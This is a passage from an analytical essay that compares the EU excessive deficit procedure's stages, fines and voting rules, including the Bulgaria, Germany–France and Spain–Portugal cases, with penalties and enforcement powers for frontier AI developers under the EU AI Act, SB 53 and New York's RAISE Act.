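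A government that has taken effective action may still miss its target, for instance because of a disaster or a deep recession. In exceptional circumstances, the Council can revise the recommendation, normally allowing one more year, rather than treat the government like one that ignored it.

### Abeyance and closure

If the government complies, the procedure goes into abeyance, which means it stays open but nobody takes further steps and the time limits stop running. The Commission states publicly that the measures seem sufficient, provided the government carries them out fully and the economy develops as forecast. Eight procedures are currently in abeyance, including those against France and Italy.

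Abeyance is useful because it keeps a case open without moving to the next step, which would punish a government that is doing what the Council asked. If the case were closed early and the government later changed course, the process would have to start again with a new report. While the case stays open, the Commission keeps monitoring, and the Council must act immediately if a euro state's measures turn out to be inadequate.

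The Council can close a case only when final figures show a deficit below 3% and the Commission forecasts that it will stay there in the current and following year. If the case concerned debt, the state must also have kept to its corrective path. According to Federalna, Italy's case could close in spring 2027 if the final 2026 figures and the spring forecast confirm that it has corrected its deficit.

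A government can cite the relevant factors to avoid having a case opened, but they play no part in the decision to close one, which depends on results. The same approach seems right for AI. A developer's circumstances may be a good reason not to put it under stricter supervision, but they are a poor reason to end that supervision while the original problem remains.

### What happens when a government does not act

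The Council can formally find that a state has taken no effective action. It can then publish its recommendation, which the Treaty otherwise keeps confidential, and it reports the failure to the European Council, where the heads of state and government meet. This is the last step in Article 126 that applies to every member state. If the state is outside the euro, the Council can only issue a new recommendation.

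For the 21 euro states, the finding makes a first fine possible. The Council must also decide within two months whether to give formal notice, a binding instruction to reduce the deficit. The notice contains a new spending path and suggested measures for keeping to it. The Commission can send staff to the country to examine what the government is doing.

If the government ignores the notice, the Council must impose sanctions within four months. Article 126 lets the Council require the state to publish extra information before it issues bonds, ask the European Investment Bank to reconsider its lending, demand a deposit that earns no interest, or impose a fine. The regulation makes a fine the normal choice, and the Council can add the other sanctions to it. The Council must then make the sanctions harsher every six months unless the state has complied.

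### Two fines, both now much smaller

The two fines have different legal bases. A country found not to have taken effective action can be fined up to 0.02% of the previous year's GDP under a 2011 regulation that applies only to the euro area. A country that ignores a notice can be fined up to 0.05% of GDP for each six-month period under the regulation on the corrective arm.

Both ceilings used to be about ten times as high. The April 2024 reform, summarised in the European Parliament's *Excessive deficit procedure* (2024), cut the maximum fine after an ignored notice from 0.5% of GDP to 0.05%. The maximum fine at the earlier stage stayed at 0.2% because legislators were in a hurry and did not amend the 2011 regulation. The Commission proposed amending it on 2 October 2025. According to Votemap's *Anpassning av äldre förordningar om EU:s ekonomiska styrning till reformen från 2024*, Parliament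 approved the agreed text on 6 October 2026, by 450 votes to 135 with 75 abstentions. By 24 November the Commission was applying the new ceiling of 0.02%.

BILL's legislative tracker entry, *Alignment with the EU economic governance framework and further simplification*, describes this fine as payable every six months too. A state that kept ignoring its recommendation could then pay more than once before the Council moved to sanctions for ignoring a notice.

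The European Commission suggested the cuts to "de-constrain" the use of financial sanctions, after a 2020 review found that both it and the Council were reluctant to impose them. The amended regulation also drops a deposit that the Council could demand when it opened a case. The case for smaller fines is plausible, because a minister may agree to take €20 million from a neighbour but not €200 million. But it assumes that the size of the fines held ministers back, and they may simply dislike punishing each other.

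The reform left the fines for false statistics unchanged, so the maximum fine for misreporting a deficit is now ten times the fine for failing to act on one. EUalive's *Brussels moves to fine Bulgaria over budget blowout months after euro entry* reports a claim by Simeon Djankov, chair of Bulgaria's Fiscal Council, that the country understated its 2025 deficit by about €1.4 billion. If investigators confirmed the claim and found intent or serious negligence, the usual starting point of 5% of the misreported amount would give a fine of €70 million, compared with the fine of at most €23 million that the Commission wants to impose on Bulgaria for overspending.

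### Bulgaria

Bulgaria adopted the euro on 1 January 2026. On 10 July, the Council opened an excessive deficit procedure against it (Bonini 2026, *Bulgaria, il Consiglio UE avvia la procedura per deficit eccessivo*). The Council limited Bulgaria's net expenditure growth in 2026 to 4.2%.

On 24 November the Commission estimated that actual growth would be 10.7%. After deducting the allowance for defence spending, it put the deviation at 2.3% of GDP, more than seven times the yearly threshold of 0.3% at which the control account can lead to a report on a state with high debt. The Commission expects a deficit of 5% of GDP in 2026 and 4% in 2027. It accepted that the measures planned for 2027 would bring spending growth down to 2.5%, within the limit, but considered Bulgaria's response insufficient overall. It therefore recommended a finding that Bulgaria had not taken effective action.

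| Step | Time limit | Applies to | Bulgaria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council finds an excessive deficit and issues a recommendation | Normally four months after the reporting date | All states | 10 July 2026 |
| Government takes effective action | Six months at most, or three in serious cases | All states | Commission judged the response insufficient on 24 November 2026 |
| Council finds that there was no effective action | Immediately after that deadline | All states | Ministers meet on 11 December 2026 |
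| Fine of up to 0.02% of GDP | After the finding | Euro states | About €23 million |
| Formal notice | Two months after the finding | Euro states | By 11 February 2027 |
| Fine of up to 0.05% of GDP for each six months | Four months after the notice | Euro states | By 11 June 2027, about €58 million each time |
| Closure | When the deficit is below 3% and the Commission expects it to stay there | All states | Unlikely before 2028, as the forecast for 2027 is 4% |

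*The dates in 2027 assume that ministers adopt the finding on 11 December, that the Council uses all the time it has, and that Bulgaria then ignores the notice.*

The ministers have not yet decided. EUalive expects them to take up the case on 11 December but says a decision on the fine might not come until early 2027.

The proposed fine is tiny compared with the overspending. A deviation of 2.3% of GDP is about €2.6 billion, so even the maximum fine would cost Bulgaria less than one cent for every euro it overspent. If the dispute led investors to demand an extra tenth of a percentage point in interest, Bulgaria would eventually pay about €38 million a year more on its current debt, which is more than the fine. The fine is too small to deter a government, so any deterrent effect has to come from the embarrassment and from what might follow.

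### Prime Minister Radev's objection

Rumen Radev, Bulgaria's prime minister, called the proposal unfair, according to The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026). He said that other countries with excessive deficits are failing to reduce them at all, while Bulgaria plans the largest reduction of any from 2026 to 2027. He also said that the 2026 budget came very late, after an April election and a change of government in May. And he argued that fines under the old rules were so large that nobody ever imposed them, so Bulgaria is merely the first country to reach this stage since they became small.

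Radev's last point describes the reform's purpose. The Commission lowered the fines so that it could use them, and some country had to be first. Being first may feel arbitrary to Bulgarians, but it doesn't make the assessment wrong.

The complaint about timing is stronger. The Council set a 4.2% limit on spending growth for the whole of 2026 when half the year had passed. If Bulgaria had spent evenly through 2025, and its spending in the first half of 2026 was already 10.7% higher than a year earlier, it would have had to cut spending in the second half to 2.3% below the previous year's level to meet the limit. Few governments could do that without stopping payments. But by Radev's own account, the 2026 budget appeared only at the end of July, a few weeks after the Council had set the limit, so the government could at least have moved towards it. Mediapool reports that Bulgaria's finance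 ministry conceded that the proposed fine was mainly due to the 2026 budget and less to the 2027 one.

The comparison with other countries isn't really a defence against the charge, since the Council compares each government's spending with its own path. But this test, like the grades for draft budgets, doesn't measure danger. Bulgaria's debt is about 33% of GDP, among the lowest in the EU, and its finances threaten its neighbours less than the finances of several states whose cases are in abeyance. The EU is about to punish Bulgaria for disobedience even though the risk is fairly small. An AI regulator that scored developers against their own frameworks would sometimes punish a careful company most harshly because it broke an ambitious promise.

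Any EU state can face the procedure, but only those that use the euro can be fined. Some Bulgarians have linked the fine to their country's entry into the euro. The Commission replied that the procedure applies with or without the euro, according to The Sofia Globe's *European Commission* (2026). If Bulgaria had joined the euro a year or two later, the Council could not have imposed a fine.

### Hungary, Germany and Lithuania

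Hungary's case shows what would have happened then. Economy Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis told the European Parliament on 24 November that Hungary and Bulgaria were both "particularly serious cases of non-compliance", and the Commission recommended the same finding for each. Hungary has kept its own currency, so it faces neither a notice nor a fine, although its debt is more than twice Bulgaria's as a share of GDP. The Council can put financial pressure on Hungary only through EU funding.

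The Commission decided that opening excessive deficit procedures against Germany and Lithuania was not justified at this stage, despite the poor grades for their draft budgets, Federalna reports. The regulation allows for this decision in several ways. Because Lithuania's debt is low, every relevant factor counts. Both countries also have permission to exceed their spending paths for defence, and in such cases the Commission and the Council may decline to reach a conclusion. That permission probably mattered most for Germany, whose debt is above 60%.

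A poor grade in the routine review therefore doesn't lead automatically to a case. The Commission has wide discretion over whom to pursue, which lets it take account of a war in a neighbouring country but also exposes it to suspicions of favouring large countries. It can answer those suspicions only by publishing its reasons, and the Pact requires a public explanation at most of these points. By contrast, SB 53 doesn't require California's attorney general to explain why the state has not sued a developer.

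### Suspending EU funds

Many governments receive EU money for roads, railways, research and poorer regions. When the Council finds that a state has taken no effective action, the Commission must propose suspending part of this money. This arrangement, called macroeconomic conditionality, applies to states inside and outside the euro.

The Commission normally starts with commitments, which are promises of money for future projects, so work already under way continues. It turns to payments only in serious and urgent cases. In a first case, the suspension can cover at most a quarter of the next year's commitments or 0.25% of GDP, whichever is lower. For Bulgaria, 0.25% of GDP is nearly €290 million, more than twelve times the proposed fine. The Council lifts the suspension once the state complies, so a government can get the commitments back, but not a fine.

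Radev has ruled out any suspension and calls the matter a standard procedure, but Dombrovskis expects the finding to lead to the first steps towards a suspension. Radev may still be right about the result, because the Council has used its power to suspend funds very cautiously. In March 2012 it suspended €495 million of commitments to Hungary, starting the following year, but lifted the suspension in June, before it took effect.

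The penalty may also be unfair, because the finance ministry causes the breach but a region waiting for a new railway line bears the loss. The same problem would arise with AI if a regulator restricted a model that hospitals or small companies depended on.

### The AI Act's powers

The AI Act lets the Commission choose which of its powers to use, with a few conditions on the most intrusive ones, whereas Article 126 sets a fixed order of steps.

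Besides relying on the compute threshold, the Commission can itself place a model in the systemic-risk category. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can prompt this with a qualified alert, which it sends if it suspects that a model belongs in that category or poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert must include reasons. The Commission doesn't have to act on it, but the panel still has a formal way to raise a case, which the European Fiscal Board lacks. After a designation, the provider must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

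The Commission usually asks for documents and information next. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider to clear up misunderstandings before taking any formal step. The Commission sent its first information requests under these powers on 24 August 2026, 22 days after the powers took effect. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the documents don't settle the question, the AI Office can run its own evaluation of the model.

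The Commission can then require the provider to comply with its duties under the Act. If an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can demand measures to reduce it. It can also tell the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these requests, but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. A provider can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it sees no further reason to act.

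This last option resembles abeyance under the fiscal rules, except that abeyance keeps the case open. That seems better suited to AI, where a provider may release a much stronger model within months of making its commitments. The Commission could achieve something similar by writing review dates into the commitments.

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it finds that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

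A provider can incur this fine at almost any stage, simply by refusing to answer a request or denying the AI Office access for an evaluation. Under the Pact, a government that submits a vague report only moves closer to a fine. The AI Act's approach is better here, because a supervisor that can't get information early has little basis for its later decisions.

### Penalties in California and New York

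The American state laws have few such steps. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million, depending on how severe the violation is. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These limits are a tenth of those in the version that the legislature passed in June 2025, which would have allowed $10 million and $30 million. The EU also cut its first deficit fine tenfold.

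Expressing each maximum as a share of a year's income makes the laws easier to compare. The figures for companies assume annual revenue of $10 billion.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pact, after a finding of no effective action | 0.02% of GDP | 1¾ hours of the country's GDP |
| Pact, after an ignored notice | 0.05% of GDP for each six months | Almost 4½ hours of GDP, twice a year |
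| AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover | 11 days of revenue |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 53 minutes of revenue |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | 53 minutes, then just over 2½ hours |

California could multiply its penalty by proving several violations, but it would have to prove 300 to match the European maximum for such a company.

Suppose this company expected to gain $50 million by skipping a test it had promised and releasing a model a week earlier. A $1 million penalty, even if it were certain, would not change the decision if money were all that mattered. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine would be $300 million, so skipping the test would stop being worthwhile once the company thought it had at least a one in six chance of paying the full amount. Companies also worry about customers, staff and later lawsuits, which is probably why SB 53 has any force. A court ruling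 that a developer broke its own safety framework could cost it far more than the penalty.

### Starting softly with a severe step in reserve

The best-known argument for enforcing rules in steps comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They begin by observing that some company managers want to obey the law, some obey only if it pays, and many have both motives. A regulator that immediately punishes every lapse will antagonise managers who would have cooperated, and they may start hiding problems. But if the regulator only ever uses persuasion, other managers will take advantage.

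Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend that the regulator start with persuasion, become tougher only if the company doesn't respond, and ease off again when it starts to cooperate. They picture the measures as a pyramid. Most cases end at the wide base, with a conversation or a warning. Fines are higher up, and the narrow top is a measure that can put a company out of business, such as revoking its licence.

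The regulator rarely uses the sanction at the top of the pyramid, but the lower levels depend on it. A company takes a warning seriously when it knows that each refusal brings a harsher response and that it would eventually lose. The intermediate steps are equally necessary, because a regulator whose only sanction is closing a company will hardly ever dare to use it, especially against a large employer, and the company knows this.

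The Pact fits this theory well at the base but poorly at the top. It has reports, recommendations, deadlines, abeyance and public findings, and enforcement eases when a government cooperates. But its largest fine is now about 0.1% of GDP a year, which a determined government could easily pay. Ayres and Braithwaite would probably have added small fines while keeping a severe measure in reserve, whereas the EU shrank its large fines into small ones. The most severe consequence of persistent overspending comes from investors, who can refuse to lend, and no EU official controls that.

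The AI Act comes closer to the full pyramid because the Commission can take a model off the European market. Under the Pact, nobody can withdraw a government's budget or suspend a state's membership of the euro. Article 126 even rules out the EU's ordinary court action against states that break its law for every stage of the procedure up to and including formal notice. The nearest fiscal equivalent is suspending EU funds, because the EU then withholds money it controls instead of asking an unwilling state to pay. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials the power to remove a model from the market because it is dangerous.

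Removal has limits as well. An order covers only the EU, so a company could go on developing the model, using it internally and selling it elsewhere. If the company has published the weights, the order would not remove copies that people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a model that millions of Europeans use at work would also cause an outcry, which could make the Commission as reluctant to use this power as it was to propose fines of 0.2% of GDP. Restricting a model, for example by switching off one dangerous function or limiting who may use it, is therefore probably the more credible threat in most cases. To switch off a dangerous function, though, the AI Office must know which one it is, and that depends on earlier evaluations.

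## Who decides on penalties, and whether the threat works

Every step against a government under Article 126, from the first finding to any fine, needs a decision by other governments' finance ministers. A government can't vote on its own case, but it can vote on others' while its own is open. France and Italy, which are both in the procedure themselves, will have a vote when Bulgaria's case comes before the ministers on 11 December.

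### Why ministers go easy on each other

A minister who votes to punish a colleague gets little in return, because sounder budgets in one country benefit the whole euro area and each of the other countries receives only a small share, usually years later. The drawback is more immediate. The colleague will be at the next meeting and may have a vote on something the minister badly wants, such as more time to reduce the deficit in the minister's own country.

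Leniency therefore works a bit like insurance. Ministers tolerate somewhat looser budgets abroad and can expect friendly votes if their own country gets into trouble. Ministers from countries with sound finances have less use for this insurance, which helps explain why some of them have argued for strict enforcement. But no country can be sure its finances will stay sound. Germany, which had pressed hardest for the Pact in the 1990s, was among the first to break the 3% limit.

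### Germany and France in 2003

The Commission completed its report on Germany's deficit on 19 November 2002 and its report on France's on 2 April 2003, according to *The European Court of Justice and the Stability and Growth Pact*. The Council agreed that both deficits were excessive and told both governments to correct them by 2004. In autumn 2003 both deficits were still above 3% of GDP. The Commission asked the Council to find that neither government had done enough and to give both formal notice. According to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*, the Commission wanted a reduction of at least 0.8% of GDP in 2004 and a deficit below 3% by 2005.

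The ministers voted on 25 November, and the proposals fell short of the required majority. Under the rules at the time, only the other eleven euro states could vote on giving notice to Germany. Their weighted votes totalled 60, and the proposal needed two thirds, or 40, so any group with 21 could block it. France had 10 votes, and so did Italy, whose own deficit was not far below 3%, so the two needed only one small partner to block the proposal. When the ministers turned to France's case, Germany could use its own 10 votes in return.

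The ministers then adopted their own conclusions. They put both procedures on hold and welcomed the two governments' public commitment to "take all necessary steps" to get below 3% in 2005, the same year the Commission had proposed. The disagreement was mostly about legal force. The Commission wanted formal notice, which is the last step before sanctions, whereas the ministers relied on the two governments' own promises.

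### What the Court annulled

The Commission sued the Council and won half its case in July 2004. The European Court of Justice refused to rule on the failed vote, according to its *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004). It reasoned that when a proposal doesn't get a majority, no decision exists for a court to annul.

The Court annulled the conclusions. The regulation on the corrective arm allows a procedure to go into abeyance only if the state is complying with what the Council told it to do. The ministers had instead made abeyance depend on the governments' own commitments. They had also changed the Council's earlier recommendations without a new proposal from the Commission and under the wrong voting rules.

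The ministers can therefore let a case stall by failing to agree, but they may not formally suspend it on their own terms. Daniel Gros, then director of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told VOA that on fines "it is the council that has the last word", though the ruling limited which procedures it could use. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, read the judgment as leaving the Council free to ignore the Commission's recommendations.

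The ruling had even less practical effect. In a communication summarised in *Commissie*, the Commission accepted 2005 as the deadline after all, because both governments had reason to rely on it until the ruling. Germany missed that deadline too, and the Council closed both cases in 2007. Judges could stop the ministers from exceeding their powers but had no good way to make them act.

### Voting in reverse

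The 2011 reform tried to solve this by changing what happens when ministers can't agree. Under *Sanctions in the corrective part of the Stability and Growth Pact*, a chapter of the 2011 regulation, the Commission must recommend a fine within 20 days of a finding that a euro state has taken no effective action. The fine then passes unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within 10 days, a procedure known as reverse qualified majority voting.

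Reverse voting makes a fine much harder to block, as Bulgaria's case shows. An ordinary qualified majority of the other 20 euro states requires at least 11 of them, with at least 65% of their combined population. Germany and France have over 40% of that population, so under ordinary voting they and any third state could block a proposal. Under reverse voting, opponents would need at least 11 states with at least 65% of the population to stop a fine.

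However, the reverse vote applies only to the fine. The finding that must come first still needs an ordinary majority, because the Treaty requires one and a regulation can't override the Treaty. In the Fiscal Compact, euro governments promised to support the Commission's proposals in deficit cases unless a qualified majority of them objected. That promise is useful, but a minister's vote would still be valid if it broke the promise. Bion reports in *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council on reform* that the 2026 amendments will make sanctions more automatic and less severe.

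Reverse voting also gave the Commission much more influence over the outcome, since a fine it proposes takes effect unless ministers reject it, and there can be no fine without its proposal. In its 2025 proposal, the Commission acknowledges that the reform increased its role and that it then refrained from proposing financial sanctions.

The first test came in 2015, when France appeared to have fallen well short of the adjustment it owed, but the Commission wrote that the evidence "does not allow to conclude on no effective action". *Three risks that must be addressed for new European Union fiscal rules* (2024), a policy brief from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, describes the double negative as a way to avoid sending the Council a proposal. Jean-Claude Juncker, then the Commission's president, later said it had been lenient "because it is France".

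### Spain and Portugal in 2016

In July 2016 the Council did make the finding, against both Spain and Portugal. It concluded that Spain's effort was far below what it had recommended in 2013, and that Spain had even loosened its budget in 2015 (Council of the EU, 2016). The law now obliged the Commission to propose fines. The starting amount was 0.2% of GDP, or €2.16 billion for Spain and €359 million for Portugal.

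The regulation allowed a reduction for exceptional economic circumstances, meaning a severe downturn or an unusual event outside the government's control. Neither country qualified, because Spain's economy had grown by 3.2% in 2015 and Portugal's had been recovering since 2013. But a government could also send the Commission a reasoned request, and both did so within a week of the finding.

Portugal pointed to its past budget cuts and reforms, argued that a fine would make it harder to reduce the deficit, and mentioned the uncertainty after Britain's vote to leave the EU. The Council of the EU's *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2350* (2017) rejects the argument that a fine would make it harder to reduce the deficit, because Portugal could pay 0.2% of GDP and still correct its deficit. It accepts the argument about past cuts and reforms. Portugal had reduced its deficit by more than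 5% of GDP between 2010 and 2014, excluding one-off items, and had now promised to tighten its 2017 budget by 0.6% of GDP instead of 0.35%.

Spain's record was harder to defend. The Council had asked for a cumulative fiscal effort of 3% of GDP between 2013 and 2015, and by one of the Commission's two measures, Spain had delivered none. Spain blamed unexpectedly low inflation, but according to *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2351* (2017), faster growth had largely made up for that. The decision still cancels the fine, citing Spain's reforms since 2012, the difficult economic conditions (unemployment had peaked at 26.1%) and new commitments from a caretaker government, some of which still needed a vote in parliament.

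Both governments therefore escaped fines largely because of what they had done before the breach and what they promised to do after it. These may be good reasons for forgiveness, but almost any government can offer similar ones. The European Commission's *Stability and Growth Pact* (2016) notes that the Council followed the Commission's recommendations entirely when it cancelled the fines. A minister who still wanted a fine would have needed a qualified majority to change the recommendation. That rule was designed to protect fines, but in this case it made the cancellation harder to block.

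Bruegel recounts that some critics called this the death of the 2011 reform. Portugal still left the procedure in 2017 and Spain in 2019, though both economies were growing and their deficits might have fallen anyway.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in 1968. A penalty deters a breach if

p × F > G

where p is the probability of having to pay, F is the size of the penalty and G is the gain from the breach. Bulgaria's largest possible first fine is about 1/115 of its extra spending. If the government had thought there was an even chance of paying, the expected fine would have been 1/230.

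The gain is smaller than the overshoot, because the government has to borrow the money and somebody will eventually repay it. The gain is mostly political, such as a pension increase before an election, and nobody can measure it exactly. But if ministers value the extra spending at even 1% of its cost, they gain more than they lose by paying the full fine.

The case for smaller fines depends on how likely the Council is to impose them. Cutting the fine to a tenth strengthens the threat only if that likelihood rises more than tenfold. If the Council had imposed the old fine in one case out of 20, it would now have to impose the new one in more than half of all cases. In fact it never imposed the old fine, so any use of the smaller one would be an improvement. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, which gives this approach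 some support. It's less clear that this holds for a finance ministry, which can calculate that a guaranteed fine of 0.02% is cheap.

### Reputation, interest rates and EU money

A government risks its reputation as well as a fine. Bruegel argues that the excessive deficit procedure works mainly through stigma. Prime Minister Radev made a similar point to reporters, calling the fine "symbolic" financially but "of course reputational", and complained that the opposition was using it with great enthusiasm (The Sofia Globe). The EU can embarrass a government this way without spending anything, but the government can shift the blame. Radev blames the opposition for the deficit, and some voters will presumably agree because his cabinet took office only in May.

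Lenders may also react to a finding, and the effect depends on how much a country owes. If a finding raises a government's interest rate by 0.1 percentage points, Italy, with debt of 138.9% of GDP, would eventually pay an extra 0.14% of GDP a year, seven times the largest first fine. Bulgaria, which has much less debt, would pay only 0.03%. A finding can also lead to the suspension of EU funds and make a country ineligible for the Transmission Protection Instrument, under which the European Central Bank can buy a government's bonds if investors sell them without good reason. For a country with high debt, losing that protection during a crisis could be far worse than any fine in the Pact.

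These consequences deter governments, but they also make the Commission and the Council reluctant to act. Bruegel calls this a "no-escalation bias" and describes escalation as a nuclear option. The institutions have usually issued a new recommendation with a later deadline instead. In 2024 Bruegel suggested reducing the fines to symbolic amounts, which is close to what the EU has since done. But a finding against a highly indebted state would still put its EU funds and central bank support at risk, so smaller fines remove only the mildest reason to hesitate. Bulgaria is an easy first case because it has so little debt that it is unlikely to need the central bank's help. A Commission decision on a country like France or Italy will show more clearly whether the reform has changed anything.

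### What the studies find

The widest record of compliance comes from the secretariat of the European Fiscal Board, and Larch, Malzubris and Santacroce describe it in *Numerical Compliance with EU Fiscal Rules* (2023). For each country and year since 1998, they checked the published figures against four rules, on the deficit, the debt, the structural balance and spending growth. Countries complied in just over half of the cases, with Sweden and Luxembourg near the top and France and Italy near the bottom. In its latest assessments, in November 2026, the Commission found eight of 17 draft budgets compliant, according to The Brussels Times. That share is similar, although the assessments measure something different.

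A compliance rate can't show what governments would have done without the rules. De Jong and Gilbert came closer to an answer in *Fiscal discipline in EMU?* (2020). They used the Council's recommendations to euro states in the corrective arm, and the budget data available at the time, to estimate how governments normally adjust their budgets to debt and the state of the economy. They then tested whether governments made larger adjustments when the Council asked for them. Governments did, though more fully in their plans than in the results. The procedure therefore seems to have had some effect even though no government paid a deficit fine in those years.

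The effect on lenders is harder to interpret. *Thou Shalt Not Breach* (Diaz Kalan, Popescu and Reynaud, 2018) compared the borrowing costs of the 28 countries then in the EU from 1999 to 2016. Countries in the excessive deficit procedure paid more to borrow, even after adjustment for debt, growth and other factors. Lenders may have been reacting to the procedure, or to the same bad news that led the Commission to open it.

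All of this research has a selection problem. Take a country whose deficit moves randomly between 1% and 5% of GDP and averages 3%. If the Commission opens a case after a year at 5%, the next year's deficit will on average be two points lower, and the procedure will look effective even if it did nothing. De Jong and Gilbert avoid part of this problem by comparing how much the Council asked for. But the Council tends to ask for the most from countries that lenders are already pressing hard, and it may ask for cuts that a government was planning anyway.

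In *Do fiscal rules constrain fiscal policy?* (2018), Heinemann, Moessinger and Yeter combined the results of 30 studies of fiscal rules around the world. On average, rules were associated with tighter budgets, but the evidence was weaker in studies that accounted for thriftier countries being more likely to adopt rules. Caselli and Wingender's finding that deficits clustered around the 3% limit also suggests that rules constrain budgets, but it is open to similar doubts.

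A 2020 review by Commission staff found that governments had changed little in response to the Commission's letters about their draft budgets, but that the process itself had encouraged them to consider the rules while drafting. Overall, the procedure probably has a real but moderate effect, with fines accounting for little of it. Anyone who evaluates AI enforcement will face the same selection problem. If regulators investigate developers mostly after serious incidents, many of those developers will have fewer incidents the following year whatever the regulator does.

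### The Commission as sole judge of AI companies

Under the AI Act, the Commission investigates a provider, decides whether it has broken the rules and sets the fine, and only the courts can overturn its decision. OpenAI has no vote on Google's fine, and neither does a national minister who wants Google to build a data centre in their country. This removes the exchange of favours that protected Germany and France in 2003.

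The Commission can also have reasons to be lenient. In 2016, after the ministers made findings against Spain and Portugal, it recommended fines of zero. The AI Office is a department of the Commission, not an independent agency. The commissioners, one from each member state, make major decisions together, and they also negotiate trade agreements and try to attract investment in AI. An official who recommends a large fine therefore has to persuade colleagues with other priorities.

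The Commission may also do nothing. The Act lets it impose fines but doesn't require it to, so a court would probably find the Commission's failure to impose one as difficult to deal with as the failed vote in 2003. Under reverse voting, a proposed fine at least takes effect if the institutions do nothing. A comparable rule for AI would require the AI Office to publish a recommendation after every confirmed breach, and the commissioners to give public reasons if they rejected it.

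### Staffing and pressure from Washington

The probability of paying a fine, p, depends on whether anyone discovers the breach. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan), while METR has six working inside Anthropic alone. At six people per company, the whole unit could cover six companies, with nobody left to respond to an incident elsewhere. If half of breaches are discovered, half of those are proven, and the Commission fines half of the proven cases, p is one in eight.

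Most of the companies the unit supervises are American, and Europe has few substitutes for their best models. A government would have to leave the EU to put itself beyond the reach of deficit fines, but an AI company can keep a product out of Europe. In 2024, Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images as well as text, and blamed the unpredictable regulatory environment. Leaving Europe altogether would lose a company a lot of revenue, so a threat to withhold a single product is more believable.

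The companies also have the US government behind them. In 2026 President Trump warned that US tariffs on European cars could rise from 15% to 25% unless the EU put a trade agreement into law by 4 July. The European Parliament approved the measures on 16 June by 440 votes to 151, according to NFFS's *EU Parliament Approves Legislation Implementing U.S.-EU Turnberry Trade Framework* (2026). The dispute was about goods, not AI, but it shows how much leverage Washington has. The EU sold about €38 billion of cars to the United States in 2024, so the higher tariff would add nearly €4 billion a year in duties if sales held up. By comparison, the largest fine under the AI Act for a company with €10 billion in turnover is €300 million.

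The US government has already objected to European fines on technology companies. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, after Reuters reported that the EU's trade commissioner was holding up the decision because of US car tariffs. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, and later that month the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner, from entering the country. The Commission imposed both fines despite the pressure, which is somewhat reassuring, but it had spent years preparing both cases, under older laws and with larger teams than the AI Office has.

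### What an early release is worth

Whether a fine of 3% of turnover is enough to deter a company depends on what it gains by breaking the rules. Suppose a developer had a turnover of €20 billion last year and earns extra profit equal to 1% of this year's turnover for each month it brings a release forward. It can release the model sooner by skipping evaluations that the AI Act requires. The maximum fine, based on last year's turnover, would be €600 million.

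| Turnover this year | Gain from each month | Head start worth as much as the fine, if the fine is certain | The same, if the chance of a fine is one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €200 million | 3 months | 11 days |
| €40 billion | €400 million | 6 weeks | 6 days |
| €60 billion | €600 million | 1 month | 4 days |

*All the figures are invented for illustration. Beyond the head start shown, the expected fine no longer deters the company.*

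The lower rows matter because the Act calculates the ceiling from the previous year's turnover, while the gain depends on current sales. A company that triples its revenue in a year faces a fine of at most 1% of its current revenue. Frontier developers have sometimes grown this fast, so the same percentage deters them less than it deters an older firm of equal size. Government budgets don't have this problem, because a country's GDP changes by only a few per cent a year.

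The assumed gain of 1% a month could easily be too high or too low. A week's lead may be worth almost nothing if rivals' models are just as good, or a great deal if customers sign long contracts with whoever is first. A company also risks lawsuits and lost customers, just as a government risks higher interest rates. The Commission could estimate the gain in each case and set the fine above it where the ceiling allows. It could also restrict the model until the developer has run the missing evaluations, which would directly remove part of the gain and which a developer couldn't dismiss as a business expense as easily as a fine.

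### If states had to judge one another on AI

Under an international agreement to limit frontier AI, governments would probably be responsible for the developers on their territory, and other governments would decide whether they had kept to the limits. The problem of 2003 would then return in a harder form, because nearly all frontier developers are in the United States or China. The closest existing model is probably nuclear inspection, in which the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. Both countries have a veto there, so either could block any penalty against itself.

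Taking away the accused state's vote, as Article 126 does, would help less than it seems. France and Germany each lost the vote on their own case but could still vote to protect the other. The United States and China are rivals, so they might instead accuse each other at every opportunity. But if both were over the limit at once, each would have a reason to keep quiet about the other. Smaller states that depend on American or Chinese models would hesitate to vote against either country.

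World trade law offers a precedent for reverse voting between countries. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the ruling, because adopting it required everyone's consent. The World Trade Organization reversed this, so a ruling stood unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The system worked fairly well for two decades, and powerful countries lost many cases. Then the United States, unhappy with the appeal judges, blocked new appointments. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear an appeal, so a government that loses a case can now stall the ruling by appealing.

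Reverse voting can therefore overcome reluctance among many states, but one large state may still disable the body that makes the rulings. The drafters of an AI agreement could make this harder by letting inspectors and judges stay in office until members agree on their successors, so that a government that refused to appoint anyone would only prolong the terms of the people it objected to.

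## Exceptions for emergencies and competition

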